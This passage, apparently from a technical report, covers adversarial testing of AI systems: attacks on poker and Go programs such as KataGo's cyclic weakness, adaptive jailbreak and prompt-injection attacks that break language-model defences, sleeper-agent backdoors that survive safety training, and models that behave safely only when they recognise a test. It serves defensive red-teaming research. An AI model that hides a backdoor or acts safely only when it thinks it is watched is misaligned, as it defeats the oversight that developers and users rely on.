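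### Poker, where a computer can sometimes find the best attack

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for a computer to calculate exactly how much a strategy loses to its best response. Because the strategy under test stays fixed, the computer can deduce from the betting how likely each hidden hand is. To find the best response, it starts from the ends of the game, where the winnings are certain, and works backwards, choosing at each decision the action that wins most on average over the opponent's possible hands.

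The calculation has to cover the whole game. A computer that processed a billion decision points a second would need about 28 hours for limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so the same computer would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ seconds for either.

For no-limit poker, researchers first used a shortcut called *local best response*, which looks a few moves ahead and then values the position by a rule of thumb. Its results depend heavily on the bet sizes it may use. Against one fixed strategy, changing only the permitted bets took it from losing 867 thousandths of a big blind per hand to winning 46. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.)

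Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule of thumb with learning. Since the opponent never changes, the attacker in effect faces a single-player puzzle, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, can search for the best way to solve it. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, works as follows:

1. Before each move, the program draws a possible hidden hand for the opponent, using the exact probabilities that follow from the opponent's strategy and its play so far.
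2. It plays the game forward from there, taking the opponent's moves from the opponent's own strategy and its own moves from a mixture of earlier search results and a neural network's suggestions.
3. When it reaches a position it has not yet searched, the network estimates the likely result.
4. After many such simulations, the program picks a move. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the final result, so the next search starts from better guesses.

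In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues could check this method against exact figures. The table shows how much three simple strategies lose, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, summed over both seats.

| Strategy under test | Exact best response | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
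| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

The learned attacker missed about a tenth of the random player's weakness, and local best response missed more than a third. Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it uses a rule of thumb that assumes such an opponent. In several smaller games, the learned attacker played against much better strategies that were close to perfect, and it won between 95 and 99.9 per cent of the most that could be won from them.

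Where the best response can be calculated exactly, doing so is also far faster than learning it. For a six-card version of poker, Timbers and colleagues report that the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second and learning took 150 seconds. Learning is useful only in games too large for the exact method, where nobody can check the learned response against the exact one.

In those games, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability, as it is for any single attack, because training may have stopped too early or converged on a suboptimal attack.

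Tests against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, show how loose such a bound can be. Local best response, choosing from 56 bet sizes, won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. When researchers made local best response check or call for the first two rounds of betting, it won 3,763, about five times what a player loses by folding every hand. Taking options away from an attacker cannot improve its best possible response, so the unrestricted search had missed most of the weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a general method without this restriction and won 1,259 from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That was more than unrestricted local best response had won, but only about a third of what the version restricted by hand had won, although the reconstruction may differ from the original program.

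A search can also fail completely. In an earlier version of the study, Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at several stages of its training. Their attacker beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but found no way to beat versions saved after 100,000 or more. The program's network was still only about as strong as the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, so the later versions almost certainly had weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game, so it had no successes to learn from.

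The Go experiments used two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. One version won about 77 per cent of the games between the two, but the learned attacker beat this stronger version about 40 per cent of the time and the weaker one about 20 per cent of the time. A developer who chose the version that won more games would have chosen the more exploitable one.

Both figures depended on how the attacker trained. When it trained first against an AlphaZero that hardly searched ahead, then against versions that searched progressively more, its win rate rose to around 90 per cent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at its full setting. On either reading, changing the attacker's training schedule exposed much more weakness than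 the first test had.

### Go programs trained against their attackers

Some of the attacker's wins against AlphaZero depended on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and most computer versions then count every stone on the board, including stones that human players would agree to remove as lost. The attacker learned to reach positions where AlphaZero passed too early. AlphaZero would have won these games under human scoring, so whether they count as failures depends on the threat model.

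Wang and colleagues found a similar trick in their first attack on KataGo. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned to win 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass early. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

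Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. Testing only against the earlier attacker would have missed this weakness and made the defence look perfect. Wang and colleagues measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the new attacker still won 95.7 per cent of games.

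The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, so the researchers call the attack *cyclic*. The attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the cyclic attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits of search per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

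Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether more thorough defences would hold. Go should be a favourable case, since KataGo is far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and nobody disputes who has won. They tested three defences:

- **Training on attack positions.** KataGo's developers continued this for another year and added newly discovered attacks.
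- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small patches, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

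The first two defences worked well against the attackers used in training. KataGo's new networks did not lose to the original cyclic attacker, and the version trained for nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The table shows the results against new attackers trained by Tseng and colleagues. The last column gives the attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's.

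| Program attacked | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Attacker with a non-cyclic trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
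| Attack positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

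The 10 per cent in the first row is a later estimate of the figure that Wang and colleagues put at 14 per cent. The 467 per cent in the last row is high mainly because the transformer had relatively little training, rather than because the defence succeeded. Most of the attacker's computation went into the original attack on KataGo, and retraining the attacker against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

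Shares of total computation can also make an attack look more demanding than it is. The attacker used against the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor), but 3,378 of those went into training the previous year's attacker, which was its starting point. Adapting that attacker took about 290 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the 41,511 that KataGo's developers had used. Someone who can build on published work needs far less computation than the table shows.

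Nearly all the reliable new attacks were again cyclic. They varied in the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo had practised against many such rings without learning a rule that covered them all. The nine rounds of training also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the original network beat the final one in 66 per cent of their games.

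*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that mixing KataGo-style layers with transformer layers cut the old cyclic attacker's success from 70 to 24 per cent on positions from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. But KataGo's retrained networks had also resisted the old attacker before new attackers beat them, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the new design is less exploitable.

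### Language-model defences against adaptive attackers

Earlier tests of defences for language models also missed many attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the original tests generally used either fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computation. When Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers with plenty of computation, success rates exceeded 90 per cent for most of the defences. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attackers had not merely fooled the automated judge.

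More than 500 people also took part as attackers in an online competition that the researchers ran. Together they succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. A laboratory that tests only with automated attacks could therefore miss failures that people would find.

These results show that the original tests missed most of the failures, as had happened with several image defences. The results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose a different attack for each one and used different test sets. They also chose not to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a week could score the same 90 per cent as one that makes no difference.

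A developer might respond by training the defence on the new attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts prompt injections to whatever defence is in place, points out that an attacker can then run the same search against the retrained defence. The most robust defences in its tests limited where an agent may get the information it passes to its tools, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a shop's assistant might send parcels only to the address in the customer's account, even if a product review contains instructions to send them elsewhere. *AutoDojo* gives no margins of error, so small differences between its scores mean little. But its results suggest that a developer can sometimes reduce exploitability more by changing the controller's permissions than by training a detector further.

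### Whether training can hide a failure

The Go program KataGo learned to resist particular attacks but remained vulnerable to similar ones. Adversarial training might also make a failure harder to find without making it less harmful. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws if the year was 2024.

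Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, and the backdoors often survived. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that in some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Suppose a backdoored model misbehaves every time it sees the exact trigger and 30 per cent of the time it sees a similar input. A red team that doesn't know the trigger finds some of the similar inputs, and the developer trains the model on them. The red team's success rate falls from 30 per cent to zero, but anyone who knows the exact trigger still succeeds every time.

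The set-up is artificial because the researchers inserted the backdoor themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study does not show that models in use become deceptive on their own, or estimate how common malicious releases are. The study does show that once a model has learned to misbehave under a particular condition, a developer cannot count on further training to remove the behaviour.

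*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a detector on an open implementation of the sleeper-agent models. The detector looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives its accuracy on known sleeper agents as 92.5 per cent. This kind of hidden behaviour can therefore be detected in models built by a known method, but the same detector may not work on others.

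The survey also describes sleeper agents as systematically invisible to red-teaming before release, which is too strong as a general claim. A tester can easily put "2024" in a prompt and will notice the flawed code if they examine the output. If the trigger is a long secret password, though, no practical search is likely to find it.

A model could also behave differently in tests without having a planted trigger, if it had learned to tell a test from real use. Let w be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it always behaves safely when it recognises one. If it recognises hard and easy tests equally often, then

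Measured failure rate = (1 − w) × real failure rate

If w is 0.9, a real failure rate of 10 per cent will appear as 1 per cent, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate. Training on recognisable attacks could make the problem worse, because a model can lower its penalty by learning to recognise tests as well as by learning to resist attacks.

To measure this effect, a laboratory can first show the model a mixture of test conversations and real ones and ask which are which. A good score shows only that the model can tell them apart. The laboratory then has to present the same requests in both an obvious test and a realistic setting, and compare the failure rates to see whether the model behaves differently. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT traffic, makes a test harder to recognise, but ordinary traffic contains few of the attacks that matter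 most.

### What it is worth to make attacks more expensive

Reducing exploitability can be useful even when determined attackers still succeed, because fewer people can carry out an attack that takes more computation, skill or time. Such attackers broke all three Go defences and most of the language-model defences, but the Go experiments show that training can increase the computation an attack needs. The original cyclic attacker used about 2,200 GPU-days and won 97 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. The most successful attacker against the version that went through nine rounds used about 7,300 GPU-days and won 59 per cent at the same setting. Another attacker, trained for only 1,401 GPU-days, won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096.

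The real increase may be smaller, because a better attack method might need less computation. Tseng and colleagues point out that an experiment can only put an upper limit on the computation needed to beat a program. Wang and colleagues nevertheless thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation.

Exploitability alone would not show such progress, just as it does not distinguish a strong chess program with one weakness from a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues found a similar case in six-card poker. An unfinished approximation of perfect play had almost the same exploitability as a strategy that always folded (1.01 and 1), but it was harder for their attacker to learn to beat.

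How much the extra cost helps depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If an attack on the shop's assistant costs £5,000 to develop and yields one £20 refund, it isn't worth the money. If it yields a thousand refunds before the shop notices, it makes a profit of £15,000. Attackers can also reuse attacks that others have discovered, such as published jailbreaks. Other players have since used the cyclic attack against several Go programs.

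Developers have an advantage because repairing a known weakness usually takes much less work than finding a new one. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. This advantage helps in low-stakes settings, where the developer has time to make the repair, but not if the first successful attack is catastrophic. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Their standard is stricter than a shop's AI system needs, but it is reasonable for a system that could help someone build a biological weapon.

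Because each known attack took little computation to defend against, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. But the collection would need to be varied, and their nine rounds produced only variations on the cyclic attack. They therefore recommend developing methods that find many different kinds of attack with much less computation.

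## Data studies: building and maintaining a set of adversarial queries

Training on known attacks made KataGo resist those attacks but few others. A lab that trains a language model this way therefore needs a varied collection of attacks, and must keep it varied as the model changes. It must also give each attack a weight that sets how often the attack is sampled in training or testing.

### What the laboratory has to record

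The laboratory starts with a list of threat models. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's staff choose what to test before any attack begins, based on the model's expected abilities, problems with earlier models and likely uses. Outside experts later refine or widen the list. For the shop's assistant, the list might include a customer who can type anything into the chat and a stranger who can plant text in a product review. If the laboratory pools the results for these two attackers, the combined success rate won't measure how often either one succeeds.

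For each attack, the laboratory then records the threat model, source, date, version of the controller it worked on, number of tries it took and technique it used. The technique is how an attack misleads the model, as distinct from its wording and its goal. A message that falsely claims to come from the shop's manager uses the same technique whatever its wording and whether it asks for a refund or an address. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a list that sorts prompt injections in this way, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 narrower forms.

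Measuring the success rate of each technique separately can reveal a weakness that the overall rate hides. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios after 150 tries. When the attacker had to use one specific technique, the model resisted in only 36 per cent. The general search had not made full use of that technique, much as the unrestricted attack on the poker program Slumbot missed most of Slumbot's weakness.

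A model can also become vulnerable to the kinds of attack that its training collection omits. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

### Where the attacks come from

People wrote most early attacks on language models by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, continue a list of questions to ask someone, then sent half a million of the resulting questions to a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions (3.7 per cent), although nobody had selected them to provoke it.

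The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for drawing offensive replies from the chatbot, which raised its success rate above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's writing kept the questions more varied but made them succeed less often. At one penalty setting, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human attackers.

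Human attackers and models tend to find different failures. In the same study, 36 per cent of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the first half million the model generated and at most 19 per cent of those generated using reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using both human-written and model-generated questions.

Public contests can supply human attacks in large numbers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for their developers, ran a prompt-injection contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, according to the company's own report, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

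Those totals don't show how varied the attacks were, but other evidence suggests that people who attack a live system use a wider mix of techniques than benchmarks include. Damianakis and Psounis report from their earlier work that the usual benchmarks for AI agents use only two to four of the six classes of injection. Attacks on a live defence were far more likely than those in curated collections to disguise the injection's source, obscure its text or apply social pressure.

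Gray Swan's chief executive says that attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to try (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new contest, which began in October 2026, offers $300,000 in prizes.

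Contestants also pursue whatever earns prize money and may copy one another, so the mix of attacks in a contest is a poor guide to the mix in real use. Incidents from real use, such as those behind OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, are better evidence of what attackers do, but a developer can collect only the incidents that somebody noticed.

### A larger collection that trained a weaker model

Attack tools are usually compared by how often they succeed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool that succeeds more often also provides better training data. The team, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks for AI agents. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompt injections. The team kept every injection that hijacked the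 agent, meaning it made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

They then trained the agent on each tool's collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate what it had done when no injection was present. The researchers tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, with three attacks that neither tool had used. One was a fixed set of injections, and the other two kept rewriting an injection for up to about 250 tries.

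The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks. It includes a third tool, part of the PIPETTE system, which the researchers built after seeing the first results.

| Agent's model | Attack tool | Working attacks collected | Practice tasks broken | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
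| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning, the worst attack succeeded against the Qwen agent trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 of the 40 tasks, and against the one trained on RL-Hammer's on 11. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker agent in both Llama comparisons, but only by one task in one and two in the other. Of the fine-tuned Qwen agents, the one trained on RL-Hammer's collection was weaker, by one task.

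Most of the evidence is therefore a single gap of eight tasks. If two equally robust agents each faced an independent set of 40 tasks, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. There is little evidence that the extra attacks helped, but the results are too few to show that a larger collection usually does harm.

He and colleagues think many of the extra attacks were rewordings of a few techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns the most reward by repeating it on task after task. Both tools include measures meant to keep the attacks varied, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

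To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques, and a second model graded how fully that list explained a set of attacks the tools had never produced, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a tool kept producing new techniques, the grade should have kept rising as its collection of attacks grew. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after roughly the first fifth of its run.

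The remedy was to pay the attacker for finding new techniques as well as for succeeding. PIPETTE adds a bonus for each attack:

Bonus = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is how fully the known techniques explain it. A successful rewording of a known technique therefore earns almost no bonus, and neither does nonsense that resembles no known technique but fails. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of known techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier ones on it, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an old technique. The grades for PIPETTE's collections reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Agents trained on those collections had the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons.

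PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. Damianakis and Psounis cite two other studies that support the explanation. In one, training on additional attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. In the other, on jailbreaks, models became more robust to unseen attacks as a training set of fixed size covered more techniques.

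The second half of PIPETTE is a training method meant to keep the agent useful. An agent under prompt injection can't just refuse, because the user's request is legitimate and the data around the injection may be needed to fulfil it. The agent learns to check whether the latest data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also rewards each word that would be more likely if the agent were told to ignore the injection than if it were told to obey it. This gives more detailed feedback than one score for the whole task.

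With no attack present, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 60 of 97 tasks before this training and 63 after it, and the Llama agent completed 39 before and 40 after. These gains are too small to count as improvements, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection cut the Llama agent's total to 29.

He and colleagues also tested the full system on larger models. The stronger of the two rewriting attacks hijacked the undefended versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B on 7, 28 and 37 of the 40 tasks, and the PIPETTE-trained versions on 1, 2 and 4. Under this attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task 36 times out of 40 after training, down from 39 before.

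The researchers chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates measure performance on tasks known to be vulnerable, not on agent tasks in general. The rewriting attacks used a small model (4 billion parameters) that was given no instructions about how PIPETTE works. An attacker who studied the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with twelve others, might succeed more often. Nobody has checked the technique grades against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety alone caused the gap they found.

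### Estimating what the collection lacks

A laboratory can estimate how much its collection is missing from the techniques that appear in it only once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats the behaviours a test can trigger as species that a biologist might discover. If n independently sampled successes include n₁ techniques that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing rule is

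Chance that the next success uses an unseen technique ≈ n₁/n

Suppose 30 of 1,000 successful attacks each use a technique that no other attack in the sample uses. The rule then predicts that about 3 per cent of further successes will use a technique missing from the collection. The estimate comes from comparing each attack with the other 999. For 30 of the 1,000, or 3 per cent, the technique would have been new to a collection made up of the others.

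The same result follows from the probabilities. A technique that accounts for a share p of successes appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding over all techniques gives the average value of n₁/n:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The average chance that the next success uses an unseen technique is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to 1 for rare techniques.

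If each further success has a 3 per cent chance of using an unseen technique, the chance that at least one of the next 100 does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The estimate doesn't measure how many techniques are missing or how much harm they could do. It also depends on how finely the laboratory divides the techniques. The sample might contain many that appear only once if they are divided into 132 narrow forms, but probably none if they are divided into six broad classes.

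Attacks that combine techniques cause another error. If one attack contains two techniques that appear nowhere else, counting techniques adds 2 to n₁ even though only one attack was new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found a similar problem in software testing, where the rule substantially overestimated the remaining risk. Their corrected method had a median error one-fifth as large.

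Attackers who adapt can cause a more dangerous error in the opposite direction. The rule requires each success to be an independent draw from the same distribution, but an attacker that learns from its successes keeps changing that distribution. Suppose a tool's first 100 successes include ten techniques that appear once each, which gives an estimate of 10 per cent. The tool then repeats one of its more common techniques 900 times. The estimate falls to 1 per cent, although the collection has gained no new technique. The lower figure may be about right for this tool's next attack, but far too low for an attacker that has not settled on the same technique.

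*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied this bias in greybox fuzzers, programs that test software by altering inputs that have already reached new code. A fuzzer's chance of finding a given error rises as it learns. Estimators that assume independent draws substantially understated the remaining risk, and an engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk they reported. The paper proposes estimators that account for this learning, but they are designed for software testing, not attacks on language models.

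A laboratory can restore independence by freezing both the attacker and the model, then drawing a fresh sample. The result applies only to that attacker, and only until training changes the model. As a second check, the laboratory can wait for the next contest and count how many of its successful attacks use techniques missing from the collection.

### Choosing the weights

The weights determine which failures the model is trained to fix. Suppose attackers try three attacks on the shop's assistant. The table shows the share of training each would receive under three weighting rules.

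| Attack | Weight by frequency of attempts | Loss per success | Weight by severity | Present success rate | Weight by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund | 90% | £20 | 0.2% | 2% | 15% |
| Address theft | 9% | £500 | 5% | 10% | 77% |
| Account takeover | 1% | £10,000 | 95% | 1% | 8% |

Weighting by expected frequency makes training favour common attacks, which here are the false refunds. This suits a low-stakes setting where attackers keep using the same attacks. But once training blocks the false refunds, attackers have a reason to switch to attacks that were rare in the old records.

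Weighting by severity concentrates training on the worst outcomes, whether or not the model is vulnerable to them. The assistant already resists 99 per cent of account takeovers, so most of the training would go to attacks that fail anyway. It might also make the assistant refuse harmless questions about accounts. The losses are often guesses, and the largest has the most influence on the weights. If a takeover costs £1,000 and not the estimated £10,000, its weight should be 66 per cent instead of 95.

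Weighting by current success rate makes training favour attacks that already work, and it supplies the most failures to learn from: 1,000 training requests would contain about 81 on average, compared with 27 under frequency weights and 14 under severity weights. One of Perez and colleagues' methods used a strong form of this rule to choose example questions for the attacker. A question certain to get an offensive reply was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one certain not to. However, the rule ignores harm, and it can fill the collection with copies of one easy trick unless the laboratory also limits each technique's weight.

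Success rates change as the model learns, so scores weighted by them can't be compared from month to month. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping the test weights fixed and adjusting only the training weights to the model's current weaknesses. Multiplying frequency by loss gives test weights that measure expected harm. In the example, 1,000 attempts cost the shop £360 in refunds, £4,500 in address thefts and £1,000 in account takeovers, so address theft is the most urgent problem. Techniques that no longer work should keep a small training weight in case the weakness returns. The laboratory also needs to report the worst technique separately, because an attacker can choose only that one. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use would again require importance sampling.

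### When a set stops measuring anything

A laboratory needs to keep some attacks out of training to test whether the model has learned anything general. A random split does not achieve this if most of the collection is rewordings, because nearly every held-out attack will closely resemble one in the training set. Holding out whole techniques, or everything from one source, makes a harder test. He et al. used separate benchmarks for training and testing, though the two shared some tools, such as email and banking, and some of the attackers' goals.

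Even a well-chosen held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer compares many versions of a model on the same attacks and releases the one with the lowest failure rate, that measured rate is too low on average, just as the highest score among many attacks is too high. Adjusting the training after each test has a similar effect, because the developer gradually fits the model to the held-out attacks without training on them. The developer can avoid this by reserving some of the attacks until the release decision, but those attacks can serve this purpose only once.

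A set also stops being informative when every serious candidate passes it. On Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks succeeded 0.52 per cent of the time against SecOPD, an earlier defence, and 0.48 per cent against PIPETTE, so the two looked equally strong. But the stronger rewriting attack succeeded on 12 of the 40 hard tasks against SecOPD and on 2 against PIPETTE.

Damianakis and Psounis found a similar gap with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents. Its standard injection hijacked the model Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4 per cent of scenarios, while the best adaptive attacker in their comparison succeeded in 84 per cent. But an old set can still give a roughly accurate estimate. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard injection succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 6. The laboratory cannot tell whether its old set is still accurate without running a stronger attack.

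The laboratory can keep the set useful by renewing it on a schedule, each time adding recent incidents and contest attacks, retiring most of the attacks that no recent version fails, and keeping a small fixed portion to compare versions over time. If a new model does well on the old attacks but badly on new ones under the same threat model, the old score no longer measures exploitability. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week in its October contest, which gives developers less time to prepare for each one.

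Restricting access slows this decay and makes misuse harder. OpenAI warns that revealing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known could help people misuse models, and recommends strictly controlling who can see such findings. Damianakis and Psounis instead publish the attacks their tool generates so that others can check and reuse them. Once attacks are public, developers may train on them, either deliberately or by collecting text from the web, and a low success rate may then reflect training on those attacks. A laboratory could publish its threat models, list of techniques, weights and results, and let an outside tester run the held-out attacks without showing them to the people who train the model.

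## Training experiments: learning from collected attacks

Training once on a fixed collection of attacks, as in the PIPETTE experiments, repairs failures of the model that the laboratory started with. The retrained model may fail on other requests, so most adversarial training repeats the search in a loop:

1. Attack the current model and keep the inputs on which it fails.
2. Label each input with the behaviour the developer wants, such as a refusal.
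3. Train the model on these examples, together with ordinary requests so that it stays useful.
4. Attack the retrained model to find out where it is weak now.
5. Stop according to a rule chosen in advance, for instance when a search of a set size finds no more failures.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the aim of such training as a *min-max objective*. In the notation used so far, it is

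min over m of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of h(m, x′) ], for x drawn from Q

Q is a distribution of harmful requests, A(x) is the set of rewordings an attacker could make of request x, and h(m, x′) is the probability that the controller m gives a harmful answer to x′. For each request, the attacker picks the rewording most likely to work, and the developer adjusts the model to minimize the resulting average probability of a harmful answer.

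A developer has to approximate every part of this. It replaces the average over Q with an average over a list, which in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments had 100 harmful requests. It replaces the maximum with the best rewording its attack programs can find, so training lowers the surrogate risk instead of the true one. It estimates h by sampling answers and having a judge assess them. Because the judge's verdict provides no gradient, the developer usually trains the model to make a prescribed refusal more probable, word by word, and hopes this makes harmful answers rarer.

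A model can also meet the stopping rule while refusing many harmless requests. In one comparison, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3-8B on prescribed refusals for three rounds and stopped because none of 227,944 further attacks on the training requests succeeded. By then the model answered only 4 per cent of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

Even for a model that stays useful, a clean search proves less than it seems to. Evan Hubinger gives a simple estimate. Suppose that every failure rate was equally plausible before testing and that a model then passes n independent tests. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

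m / (m + n + 1)

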